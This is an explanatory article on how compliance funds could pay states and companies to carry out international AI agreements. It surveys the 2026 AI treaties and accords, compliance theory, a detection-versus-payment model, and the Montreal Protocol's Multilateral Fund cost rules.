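# Funding and subsidies for compliance with international AI agreements

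## What international AI rules ask of states, and what that costs

In international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), states make commitments about how they and the companies on their territory build and use AI systems. Keeping these commitments costs money, because governments have to employ people who can test a model or interpret a data centre's records, and companies have to change how they work and sometimes delay a product. Some governments cannot afford this, and others see no reason to pay. A compliance fund pays parties to an international agreement part of the cost of carrying it out. The best-known one serves the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

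Here, a party is a state that has joined an agreement and must comply with it. An implementer is a company, laboratory or data-centre operator that must change its practices so that a party can comply. A regulator is the national body that applies the international rules to implementers.

None of the AI arrangements described below has a compliance fund. The closest is a global AI capacity-building fund that UN Secretary-General António Guterres has proposed, which WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) mentions in passing. One reason is that by December 2026 states had agreed to very few requirements that anyone could fail to meet.

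### What states have agreed so far

The closest thing to binding law on AI between states is a treaty on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, known for short as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The Council of Europe (2026), the human-rights organisation that drew it up, presents it as the first legally binding international treaty on keeping AI consistent with those three values. However, it does not yet bind anyone. In late October 2026, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page listed 21 signatures, one ratification (by the European Union, on 15 May 2026) and no date of entry into force.

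The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state of the Council, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. Four more ratifications are needed. The convention takes effect on the first day of the month after three full months have passed since the fifth ratification. If that ratification arrived in mid-December 2026, the convention would take effect on 1 April 2027 at the earliest.

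The United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada have signed. China has not. Parties also have some freedom over how they deal with private companies, which matters a good deal for who ends up paying. In declarations that the Dutch Treaty Database reproduces, the EU and Norway undertake to apply the convention's principles and obligations to private actors, the EU by way of its own AI Act. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" instead. Two companies doing the same work could therefore face quite different bills under one treaty. (The AI Act already binds companies that sell or use AI in the EU, but it is the law of one bloc and not an agreement that other states can join.)

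The UN's forum is far wider and creates no obligations. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, which produced a summary by the co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* highlights the summary's calls for more investment in computing power, data, skills and institutions, particularly in developing countries. The second session will take place in New York in May 2027.

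At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a multilateral framework for AI risks within a year and back it with independent oversight, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The organisers wanted common principles and methods that each state could adapt to its own system, rather than a treaty, according to Mediafax in *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* (2026). French President Emmanuel Macron told the same meeting that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed another text, the Paris Call for AI Security, dpa-AFX reported in *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* (2026).

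Developing countries have been somewhat suspicious of safety rules. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, told Goldberg in an interview in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some of them had asked whether "safety" was a way of keeping the technology from them. They wanted to discuss capacity, access and development. Dwan now sees more agreement that safety and risk management belong on the agenda, though she says this is very new. A government that suspects the rules are meant to keep it behind will not willingly pay to comply with them, so who funds compliance is likely to come up early in any serious negotiation.

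In September 2026 the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a bilateral channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets the two governments' texts side by side, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) classes the US-China arrangement as a confidence-building measure, meaning a voluntary step to make rivals more transparent to each other, and notes that the arrangement has no mechanism for enforcement or verification. States can easily drop such measures. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, calls for.

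The November talks added little that a regulator could apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, as The Standard reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In the days before the leaders met in Shenzhen, the incident channel was still not operational, and senior officials mostly passed warnings to each other directly, according to VOA (2026). Afterwards Bessent announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA reported that the understanding appears in no written statement from the talks, and at the same summit Trump declared his opposition to "any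 form of globalist regulation" of the technology.

American companies have promised more than their government has. Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary domestic accord with the White House in September 2026. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire an external auditor by the end of that month and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

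| Arrangement | Position in early December 2026 | Binding? | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatures, one ratification | Yes for parties, once in force | A chapter on cooperation and oversight, not yet in effect |
| UN Global Dialogue | First session over, second in May 2027 | No | None |
| Bridgetown framework on AI risks | A request to member states | No | Guterres asks for independent oversight; none exists |
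| US–China dialogue and incident channel | Announced; channel not operational in mid-November | No | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Oral | No | None |
| White House accord (companies only) | Auditor and standards promised | No | An outside auditor that the companies hire |

### The work that stricter rules would create

Proposals go well beyond this. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the development and release of the most advanced models in ways that others can verify and audit. Robert Trager, who works on international AI governance at Oxford, sees little chance for now of a binding agreement on the pace of development. In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026), the Greek version of an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, he proposes a new international standard-setting body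 modeled on those in global finance. Under either proposal, someone would have to apply the standards and check compliance.

Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* (2026) describes an emerging division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, national governments impose and enforce duties, and independent evaluators carry out checks. Most of the expense comes from the work of governments and evaluators. The table below lists five tasks that a strict agreement would probably involve. No existing agreement allocates their costs, so the last column is inferred from who would do the work.

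| Task | Who does it | Who pays if nobody helps |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing: permission to train or release a model above a set threshold | The developer applies, the regulator decides | The state, unless it charges fees; the developer, for the application and the delay |
| Model evaluation: tests for dangerous capabilities or behaviour | The developer, a hired evaluator or a government testing body | Whoever commissions the tests, including the computing time |
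| Incident reporting: notice of failures, breaches and near misses | The developer detects and reports; the regulator assesses and warns other parties | The developer, for logging and staff; the state, for an office that can respond at any hour |
| Data-centre monitoring: records of how operators use large groups of AI chips | The operator installs and runs the equipment; the regulator or an international body reads the records | The operator, for equipment; the state or the agreement's own budget, for analysis |
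| Inspection: visits to check that declarations are true | The regulator or international inspectors | The inspectors' employer; the operator, for staff time and protecting trade secrets |

Licensing is the most intrusive of the five, though lighter versions have been proposed. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University rejects a general licensing regime, according to Biometric Update's summary of his proposal. He would instead have developers notify a regulator in confidence when a model has serious cyber capabilities, assess the risk, and restrict access. This would need fewer officials than licensing every large model, but they would still have to understand what developers told them.

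The cost of evaluation depends heavily on whether governments run tests themselves, which remains an open question. In an article published in the Slovenian newspaper Delo in autumn 2026, the economist Lizzi C. Lee and the AI policy researcher Simon Hedlin read the White House accord as leaving most safety testing to the laboratories. They ask whether some public body should have enough computing power to run its own tests. A regulator needs a few experts to read a company's test report, but to repeat the tests it also needs secure access to the model and a large amount of computing time.

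Incident reporting looks cheap by comparison, and a hotline between two capitals costs almost nothing. The expense is in collecting the information to share. Lee and Hedlin point out that no US federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and the accord sets neither a duty to notify regulators nor a deadline for reporting. China and the United States could therefore have a working hotline and very little to send through it. Making it useful would require new reporting duties, logging at the companies and a staffed office on each side.

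Compliance can cost implementers much more than the price of equipment or paperwork. In June 2026, a US government directive required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, including customers the directive did not cover, according to Biometric Update. A fund that paid only for new equipment, such as an identity check, would not cover the resulting losses, but one that also covered lost sales could face an unlimited bill.

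### What regulators have to work with

Very few governments have a dedicated body for testing advanced AI, and the best-known ones have modest budgets. Lee and Hedlin put the annual budget of CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that is the main American testing agency, at $15 million, and that of the UK's AI Security Institute at nearly $90 million. They cite no budget document for either number and do not say whether the totals include computing time, so the figures are best read as orders of magnitude and the sixfold difference between them as approximate.

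The gap looks wider relative to the amount of work. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers one, according to Stanford's AI Index, as cited by Lee and Hedlin. If CAISSI spread its whole budget evenly over those 59 models, it would have about $250,000 for each. Dividing Britain's budget the same way would be misleading, because a testing institute can also examine foreign models. If a technical specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads (an assumed round figure), $15 million pays for 50 specialists and leaves nothing for computing time. Both bodies were set up to test and study models, so a strict agreement that also required licensing or data centre inspections would add to these sums.

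China has the opposite arrangement, with plenty of legal power but no central testing body. The Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, the planning commission and other agencies share responsibility. Lee and Hedlin report that some of these agencies lack the technical capacity for the job, while many of the most capable specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or logs. Lee and Hedlin give no budget figure, and a single figure would be hard to construct because the work is spread so widely.

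Poorer states have little existing capacity to build on. High-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents and low-income countries have six, according to figures that the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, presented at Bridgetown and Mediafax reported. The UN supports a network of 27 centres of excellence for AI capacity-building in five regions, according to WAM, but a training centre does not give a country a regulator with legal powers and paid staff.

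These shortages have different causes. The American government has chosen to keep its budget small, though it could afford to match the British institute's. A low-income country with no response team may not have the money or the people. States also have different tasks. Only those that host leading developers or very large data centres need to license and inspect them, while nearly every state has users and public services that an incident could harm. Because of these differences, a single estimate of the cost of compliance would fit neither kind of state.

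### Forms of support, and four terms that recur

Outside help can take several forms. The examples here are invented, and the sums serve only to show how each form works.

- A *grant* is money that the recipient does not repay, and it usually arrives before the work: a fund gives a small state $2 million to open an incident-response office.
- A *subsidy* lowers the price of something that the recipient still partly pays for: the fund covers 40% of the fee each time a developer commissions an outside audit.
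- A *results-based payment* follows a result that somebody has measured: the regulator receives $50,000 for each data-centre inspection that an independent checker confirms.
- A *loan* has to come back, often on easy terms: an operator borrows the price of monitoring equipment at low interest and repays it over five years.
- *Help in kind* consists of people, equipment or services instead of cash: one country's testing institute lends another two evaluators for six months. The shared regional pools of computing power that participants proposed at Bridgetown would also count.

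Whatever form its support takes, the fund has to decide how much of a recipient's bill to cover. *Incremental cost* is the extra cost of complying, compared with what the recipient would have spent anyway. If an operator would have spent $10 million on security and logging without any agreement, and the agreement requires a system that costs $13 million, the incremental cost is $3 million. The $10 million figure is hard to verify because nobody can observe what the operator would have done without the agreement, and the operator gains by understating it.

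A similar test is *additionality*, or whether the result would have happened without the payment. Signatories of the White House accord, for example, have already promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December 2026. If they keep that promise, an international fund that paid for the same audits in 2027 would add nothing. Its payments would be additional if they covered more thorough audits than the companies had planned, or audits at developers that had promised none.

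*Moral hazard* is the risk that a promise of help makes the recipient try less, or behave worse, in order to qualify. A government that had planned to finance its own testing body may shelve the plan when it hears that a fund will soon pay for one. Companies can likewise put off safety work they would otherwise have started.

*Conditionality* means attaching requirements to the money. The fund might pay half of a grant at once and hold the other half until the new regulator has published its first inspection reports. This gives the recipient a reason to get the reports published, but the fund needs its own inspectors to check their quality. A regulator too weak to produce the reports also loses money that might have helped it improve.

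## Deciding whether money can fix non-compliance

A compliance fund has to know why a party is falling short before it pays that party. A government that has nobody able to test AI models needs different help from one that could test them but prefers not to. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about whether inability or unwillingness is the more common cause of non-compliance.

### Two explanations for broken promises

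In *On Compliance* (1993), Chayes and Chayes argued that states rarely break a treaty on purpose. They treated this as a working assumption and admitted that nobody can prove it with statistics, since there is no way to decide, for example, how many quiet years on the Turkish border would offset Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. It seemed plausible to them because governments negotiate treaties with their own interests in mind, often for years, and because officials find it easier to follow an existing rule than to reopen the argument each time. When states do fall short, they mostly blamed a lack of capacity, unclear rules, or the time that large changes take.

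Lack of capacity is the cause of non-compliance that matters most for a fund. Any state can obey a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests by not testing. Cutting sulphur dioxide is harder because power stations and cars produce it, so the government has to pass a law, write detailed regulations and enforce them against other people. Most AI rules would be hard to carry out for the same reason, since companies train most of the models. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of CFCs, the best-known ozone-damaging chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not do so without technical help. Rich states also have gaps in enforcement. Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, although both countries had export controls.

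Money helps much less when the rules are unclear. The 1972 treaty limiting American and Soviet missile defences allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, and the two sides could argue about whether a radar 400 kilometres inside the border qualified. An AI agreement that required parties to report "serious incidents" would have the same problem, and an agreed definition would help more than a grant. When a party just needs time to comply, waiting is often enough. The START treaty gave the two nuclear powers seven years to make their cuts, so in the second year both would have been far above the final limits without being in breach.

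Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is generally high but doubt that it proves much. They imagine a school board member who finds that orchestras make no more mistakes after a 75% cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She has overlooked that the orchestras now play easier pieces. In the same way, states choose which treaties to sign, and they tend to choose ones they can keep without much effort. What has to be held constant is a treaty's depth, which Downs and colleagues define as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. (A shallow treaty therefore tends to have a low incremental cost.)

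Their model of a tariff treaty shows why deeper treaties need stronger punishment. Without a treaty, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff. Both gain from lower tariffs, but each gains even more by cheating while the other complies. To deter this, the cheated country returns to high tariffs for a while. Two periods of retaliation are enough to protect a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%. With larger cuts, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so retaliation has to last longer, and even permanent retaliation cannot protect a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on the assumed preferences and a 5% interest rate, but the general pattern is relevant to AI agreements.

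Oil tankers are a useful case for designing AI rules. Between 1954 and 1978, tankers discharged oil at three to thirty times the legal limit or more. Governments then required separate ballast tanks, which are expensive but easy to check. A port could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, at a cost to the operator of about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect. An inspector can likewise see whether a data centre has installed monitoring equipment. The penalty is harder to copy, because a data centre stays in one place and foreign governments can't detain it as they could a ship.

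Downs and colleagues think changes in technology, prices and domestic politics have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They also accept that the deep arms cuts at the end of the Cold War had little enforcement behind them. But they warn against extrapolating from easy treaties to demanding ones. If the United States and China keep their AI incident channel running, for example, that will be weak evidence that either would obey a limit on training.

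### Later evidence

Research on the European Union supports both sides. *Obstinate and Inefficient* (Börzel, Hofmann and colleagues, 2010) studied more than 6,300 violations of EU law and found that powerful member states were the most likely to violate it, which is hard to explain by a lack of resources. The best compliers were small countries with efficient bureaucracies. Among the powerful states, the United Kingdom complied much better than Italy, which had similar political weight but a far less efficient administration. So capacity matters even for states powerful enough to resist pressure to comply. *Why noncompliance* (Börzel, 2021) adds political controversy as a third explanation, alongside power and capacity.

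The point about controversy fits the warning about shallow treaties. In *Why Noncompliance?*, a review of Börzel's book, Finke writes that the EU has a limited problem with non-compliance in its internal-market rules and a more severe one in sensitive areas. For instance, most member states did not comply with the scheme to resettle migrants. Rules on advanced AI probably belong with the sensitive areas because they affect national security and industrial rivalry.

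Mbaye (2010) examined nearly 40 years of EU infringements and found support for structural difficulties as an explanation. The study also found that officials could overcome a lack of political will when they faced judicial proceedings. That is encouraging for enforcement, but an AI agreement is unlikely to start with a court like the EU's.

Some cases of non-compliance fit neither the capacity explanation nor calculated cheating. Norway, a rich country and an earlier leader on air pollution, fell far short of its 2010 target for nitrogen oxides. *Norms, Incentives, or Deadlines?* (Tveit 2018) found little support for the capacity explanation, but Norwegian policy did not look like calculated cheating either. The government introduced a tax on these emissions in 2007, too late to meet the target. A compliance fund would have had nothing useful to buy there in 2010, though an earlier deadline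 for passing the tax might have helped.

Security agreements have the clearest cases of deliberate non-compliance. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons while bound by the convention against them, until defectors exposed the programme. Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002 through an opposition group. The biological weapons convention had no inspectors, and inspections established Iran's violation only after the disclosure. More money for the ministries responsible would hardly have helped in either case.

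### When a payment changes the decision

A payment to a party that would lose by complying has to meet two conditions. Suppose complying costs the party C and brings it a benefit B, and the fund pays it T. If the party breaks the rules, inspectors detect the breach with probability p. The party then loses the payment and suffers a further penalty S, such as a fine or the end of its rivals' restraint. A party that stays out gets zero, and any benefit from other states' compliance is the same whether or not the party joins.

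A party that joins and complies ends up with B + T − C. It does at least as well as it would outside if

T + B ≥ C.

Once inside, it could also take the money and break the rules. It then saves C and gives up B. It keeps T if nobody catches it, with probability 1 − p, and pays S if somebody does, so on average it ends up with (1 − p)T − pS. Complying is at least as good if B + T − C ≥ (1 − p)T − pS, which simplifies to

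B + p(T + S) ≥ C.

A hypothetical party has C = 100, B = 30 and S = 50, in millions of dollars. It will join only if it is paid at least 70. If inspectors catch half of all breaches (p = 0.5), it will comply only if 30 + 0.5(T + 50) ≥ 100, so the payment has to be at least 90. If they catch nine in ten, about 28 is enough to make complying worthwhile, but the fund still has to pay 70 because the party won't join for less.

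If the fund offers 70 and cheating has even odds of detection, an honest party breaks even, while a cheat expects a profit of 10 (half of 70 minus half of 50). The fund would therefore attract parties that join for the money and have no reason to follow the rules.

| Chance of detection (p) | Payment needed to join | Payment needed to comply | What the fund must offer | What it must offer if S = 0 |
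|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70 | 650 | 650 | 700 |
| 0.3 | 70 | 183 | 183 | 233 |
| 0.5 | 70 | 90 | 90 | 140 |
| 0.58 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 120 |
| 0.9 | 70 | 28 | 70 | 78 |

At low rates of detection, better inspection is a cheap substitute for a larger payment. Raising p from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the necessary payment by 93, so the fund should spend up to that amount on inspectors before it raises its offer. Once p passes about 0.58, which is (C − B) divided by (C − B + S), or 70/120, better detection saves nothing more because the payment must still cover the cost of joining. If there is no penalty beyond losing the payment, better detection keeps reducing the necessary payment until detection is certain.

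Penalties on members cannot fully replace the payment. With no payment (T = 0) and p = 0.5, a penalty of 140 would make a member comply, but this party would never join, because complying costs it 70 more than it gains. Later sections describe how real agreements have paid reluctant states to join.

### Assumptions that rarely hold

The fund will not know C, because a party gains by exaggerating its costs and playing down its benefits. Suppose two states both have B = 30, but complying costs the first 80 and the second 120. Leaving detection aside, the first needs 50 to join and the second needs 90. If the fund cannot tell them apart and offers both 90, it overpays the first by 40. If it offers both 70, it still overpays the first by 20, and the second does not join.

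The arithmetic also assumes that a party gains nothing from cheating beyond the saved cost. In AI it could gain much more, because a developer that secretly trains a model while its rivals hold back may take the lead. Adding a gain of 40 from cheating to the example raises the payment needed at p = 0.5 from 90 to 170. With the same gain, the payment needed at p = 0.9 is about 72. For a state that hosts a leading developer, the gain could easily exceed any sum a fund might offer, and compliance would then depend almost entirely on detection and penalties.

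Repeating the offer every year lowers the necessary payment. At p = 0.5, it falls from 90 for a single year to about 71 a year if the party expects the same offer every year, discounts the future at 5% and loses the offer for good when caught. The party's profit is then only 1 a year, but all its future profits together are worth 20 today, and it would risk losing them by cheating. This works only while there are future payments to lose. A government that expects to lose the next election will give those payments little weight, and in a fund's final year the necessary payment goes back up to 90.

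It also matters whether the fund will really stop paying after a breach. If inspectors catch 90% of breaches but the fund acts on only half of the reports, the effective p falls to 0.45 and the payment needed for compliance rises from 28 to about 106. There is reason to doubt that the fund would act. Chayes and Chayes recall that the United States accused the Soviet Union for years of building a radar in breach of their missile-defence treaty but never seriously considered leaving the treaty. Downs and colleagues suspect that political leaders keep penalties low on purpose because they may want to break the rules themselves one day.

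Inspectors also sometimes punish honest parties. If they wrongly punish one in ten, joining becomes riskier, and the payment needed to make it worthwhile rises from 70 to about 83. A fund should therefore not try to increase detection by accusing more parties on weaker evidence. False accusations are a real danger in AI agreements because tests for dangerous capabilities are much less settled than surveys of ballast tanks.

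Finally, people comply more than such calculations predict. In *Truth or Consequences?*, Livernois and McKenna (1996) start from evidence that a surprisingly large share of firms meet pollution standards although the expected penalties are low. They explain this by adding a requirement that firms report their own emissions, and find that lower fines can then increase compliance under plausible conditions. They study firms, not states, but their finding bears on incident reporting, where a harsh penalty could lead developers to hide incidents. The two conditions are too crude to set an exact price, so they are best used to spot offers that are obviously too small or too easy to abuse.

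### Parties that would gain but cannot pay

Some parties satisfy both conditions without any payment and still do not comply. For example, complying might cost a state 100 and bring it benefits of 130, mostly in harm avoided, but its government can find only 40 this year. It needs the other 60 before the work starts, rather than a reward for complying. A results-based payment would not help, because the state could not achieve the result without the money upfront.

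When a state lacks the money to comply, the usual remedy is a grant paid in advance. A loan might work if compliance brought in money, but preventing accidents does not produce revenue to repay it. If the state lacks qualified people, even a grant may achieve little at first. A small state that receives $2 million to hire model evaluators will compete with private laboratories for very few candidates, so borrowed staff or a shared regional office may help it more than the cash.

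Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, separate support for implementing standards from monitoring of compliance. They list the first as useful for harmonising regulation and for safe development, and the second as useful mainly for managing geopolitical risks. They note that competition may make states reluctant to regulate, and that no AI body yet does much of either job. They suggest that one organisation could do both. Its staff would need to know which job they were doing in a given country.

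Many states will have both problems. A government that is short of cash and doubts that the rules serve its interests needs some money early, with the rest depending on what inspectors find.

### Telling the cases apart

Governments that do not want to comply will often say they lack the money, since that is more respectable than admitting they are unwilling and may bring in a grant. Their actions are therefore better evidence than their statements of whether funding would help. The signs below are proposed based on the cases above, and nobody has tested them as a set.

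| What to look at | Suggests the party cannot comply | Suggests it does not want to |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | It reports the shortfall itself and asks for help before the deadline | It hides the activity until outsiders expose it |
| Duties that cost little | It passes the necessary law and admits inspectors | It stalls on the law and refuses visits |
| Similar states | Those with comparable income and administration fall short too | They comply |
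| Other obligations | It misses deadlines under many agreements | It fails mainly where a rule hurts a favoured industry or a military programme |
| Spending | Its other regulators are short of staff as well | It subsidises AI developers and leaves their regulator with almost nothing |
| Offers of help | It accepts experts and equipment | It asks for cash and declines the experts |

Failure to carry out an inexpensive duty is probably the clearest sign that a state's problem isn't money. According to Wasil and colleagues, Russia refused to reschedule nuclear inspections under the New START treaty after the pandemic, although it had decades of experience hosting them. Even Chayes and Chayes, who excuse many kinds of non-compliance, think it fair to hold a state responsible for failing to pass the required laws. But a state may also refuse in order to protect companies' proprietary information.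 The United States rejected a proposed way of verifying the biological weapons convention for this reason, and AI developers would raise the same objection to inspectors who wanted to see a model's inner workings.

Comparison with similar states can mislead too. Norway would have looked unwilling beside any neighbour that had met its target, though there is little evidence that it was. In the European data, a large state with a poor record might be obstinate, badly administered or both.

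When the signs conflict, the fund can learn something about why a government isn't complying by offering help that is of little use for anything except compliance. For example, it can lend evaluators, who would help a regulator that wants to test models but be of almost no use to a government that wants to avoid testing them. If the government accepts, the fund has lost very little by offering, and the evaluators will soon find out what else the regulator lacks.

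## Choosing which costs to pay: the ozone fund's rule

Once a fund has decided that money would help a party comply, it must choose which costs to pay. The Multilateral Fund for the Implementation of the Montreal Protocol (the Multilateral Fund) has done this since 1991. It pays developing countries' incremental costs of complying, which it calculates using detailed rules. Much of its method would suit AI monitoring equipment, but the method would not work for some of the largest costs of an AI agreement.

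### Origin and size

At first, the Montreal Protocol required only developed countries to cut their use of ozone-damaging chemicals. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) recounts that developing countries had a grace period in which they could increase their use. In London in 1990, the parties tightened the limits, added more chemicals and created the fund to cover developing countries' incremental costs. The grace period had only postponed those costs, and continued growth in developing countries' use could have offset some of the cuts elsewhere.

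Developed countries finance the fund and can pay in cash, with promissory notes or through bilateral contributions. Each contributor's share follows the scale the UN uses to divide its own budget, capped at 22%, according to the *Assessment of the Funding Requirement for the Replenishment of the Multilateral Fund* (2026) by the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), which advises the parties on costs.

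The recipients are "Article 5 parties", developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of CFCs and halons per person when they came under the Protocol or at some point before 1999. The threshold is based on chemical use rather than income, so Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also qualify.

By its December 2025 committee meeting, the fund had approved $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, an average of about $420,000 per project. The fund had probably not yet paid out all of this money, since 13% of the projects were unfinished.

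The parties refill the fund every three years. In Kigali in November 2026 they agreed on $695 million for 2027–2029, the Ozone Secretariat announced, down from $965 million for 2024–2026. Only $360 million is new money, and the other $335 million is left over from earlier. Before inflation, this is the smallest new contribution since the fund's first three years. (TEAP gives $240 million for that first period, while the Multilateral Fund itself gives $160 million.)

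The money is for phasing out HCFCs and HFCs, two generations of replacements for CFCs. HCFCs also damage the ozone layer. HFCs do not, but they warm the climate, and the Kigali Amendment of 2016 requires parties to cut them. TEAP estimated the need at $1.282–1.755 billion in May 2026 and later at $1.230–1.692 billion, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*. The agreed $695 million covers 41% to 57% of the later estimate. The Secretariat calls this sum adequate. Many delegates felt that it did not reflect real needs, according to EcoPortal's *Las Partes aprobaron una reposición de 695 millones de dólares* (2026).

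Donors had some grounds for caution. The campaign group EIA reports that the United States repeatedly called the previous budget too high and doubted that the fund would approve much more than half of it. The leftover $335 million, about a third of that budget, gives the complaint some support. But money can also go unspent because countries are slow. In April 2026, 19 of the 144 countries had yet to ratify the Kigali Amendment, and TEAP assumes that they can't receive money for HFCs until they do.

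### From a national plan to a grant

A country works with an implementing agency, such as the World Bank or the UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO), to prepare a plan for a whole group of chemicals. The fund pays for the preparation and gives grants to the national ozone offices that oversee the work. A plan for HFCs must commit the country to making at least the first 10% cut without requesting more money.

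The plan then goes to the fund's Executive Committee, which has seven members from developing countries and seven from developed ones. In July 2026 the committee approved $111.3 million for 93 countries and two wider programmes, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Individual projects are often small. At one meeting UNIDO won approval for 43 projects costing $14 million in total, according to Zawya's *United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) secures funding for 43 projects*. The projects include a switch by Ecuador's whole polyurethane foam industry and new freezing equipment for Morocco's fisheries.

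After approval, the country receives the money in tranches. To request the next tranche, it has to report how it used the last one and submit a work plan. The agency's fee is added to the grant and averages 9.6% in TEAP's estimates.

### Calculating the incremental cost

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of categories of incremental costs* sets out the basic principles. A project should use the most cost-effective option, and reviewers should check that no item is counted twice and account for any savings from the change. Eligible costs include equipment, patents, retraining and the early retirement of machinery, while recurring costs are eligible only for a transition period.

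In 2017, the Executive Committee began discussing cost guidelines that would apply these principles to HFCs, and it agreed on them in December 2024, according to UNEP's *Report of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund* (2025). For most factories, the guidelines cap the grant at a set amount per kilogram of HFCs the factory uses in a year, from $9 for polyurethane foam to $16.50 for commercial refrigeration. Extra running costs have a lower limit within that cap.

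The example below uses the real limits for makers of home air conditioners, but the factory and its costs are invented. The factory uses 100 tonnes of HFCs a year, and its owner wants to switch to a refrigerant that does less harm to the climate.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Eligible use | 100 tonnes, minus 20 tonnes on a line built in 2022, after the cut-off date of 1 January 2020 | 80 tonnes |
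| 2. Capital costs | $700,000 to convert the older lines, minus $100,000 for an upgrade that the factory had already planned | $600,000 |
| 3. Running costs in the transition | $800,000 for more expensive parts, minus $240,000 saved on refrigerant (the limit is 80,000 kg × $7.60 = $608,000) | $560,000 |
| 4. Incremental cost | $600,000 + $560,000 | $1,160,000 |
| 5. Ceiling on the grant | 80,000 kg × $13.60 | $1,088,000 |
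| 6. Foreign ownership | Minus 15%, the share that a company from a developed country owns | $924,800 |

The factory would receive about $925,000, and the agency's fee would cost the fund another $89,000. If the factory had hidden its planned upgrade, its incremental cost would have looked $100,000 higher, but the ceiling would have kept the grant the same. A ceiling therefore limits overpayment when a factory exaggerates its costs, even if nobody notices the exaggeration. It also means that honest factories with unusually high costs have to pay any costs above the ceiling themselves.

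Small firms can get more per kilogram, presumably because some of their costs are nearly as high as a large firm's. The ceiling is 32% higher for refrigeration and air-conditioning firms that use 15 tonnes or less, and 40% higher for foam firms that use 20 tonnes or less. Countries that use up to 360 tonnes a year for servicing equipment get a fixed sum of between $135,000 and $360,000 for that sector to reach the first 10% cut.

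The fund may also pay to convert the same factory more than once. Some firms used its grants to switch from CFCs or HCFCs to HFCs, and they can now receive another grant to give up HFCs. An AI fund should expect repeat payments too, since monitoring equipment designed for one generation of chips may not work with the next.

### How much of the compliance the fund explains

The world has phased out 99.5% of ozone-damaging chemicals, according to the Ozone Secretariat. IGSD's *Replenishment Report* (2023) attributes the Protocol's success largely to the fund. IGSD is an advocacy group and published the report shortly before donors decided on the 2024–2026 budget. The claim is also hard to test because the fund has supported all 144 Article 5 parties, leaving no similar unfunded group for comparison.

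Trade restrictions gave countries another reason to comply. In 1997 the parties banned trade in methyl bromide, a pesticide, with states that had not accepted controls on it. In November 2025 they suspended a party's trading rights for the first time, cutting North Korea off from legal trade in HCFCs. A country that imports all its refrigerants has good reason to avoid a suspension, even if it receives no grant.

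Affordable substitutes helped too. The cost guidelines mention companies that switched from older chemicals with their own money. UNIDO reports that companies in a funded project in Brazil have begun to convert additional equipment at their own expense. It says that its projects show industry what is possible and that companies then invest to stay competitive. If so, the fund has achieved more than its grants paid for. But the companies may have been ready to convert anyway, in which case some of the grants failed the test of additionality.

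Comparing production lines built just before and just after the cut-off date would help to settle this. The fund pays to convert a line built in late 2019 but not a similar one built in early 2020, so any difference in how fast owners convert them would be fairly good evidence of the funding's effect.

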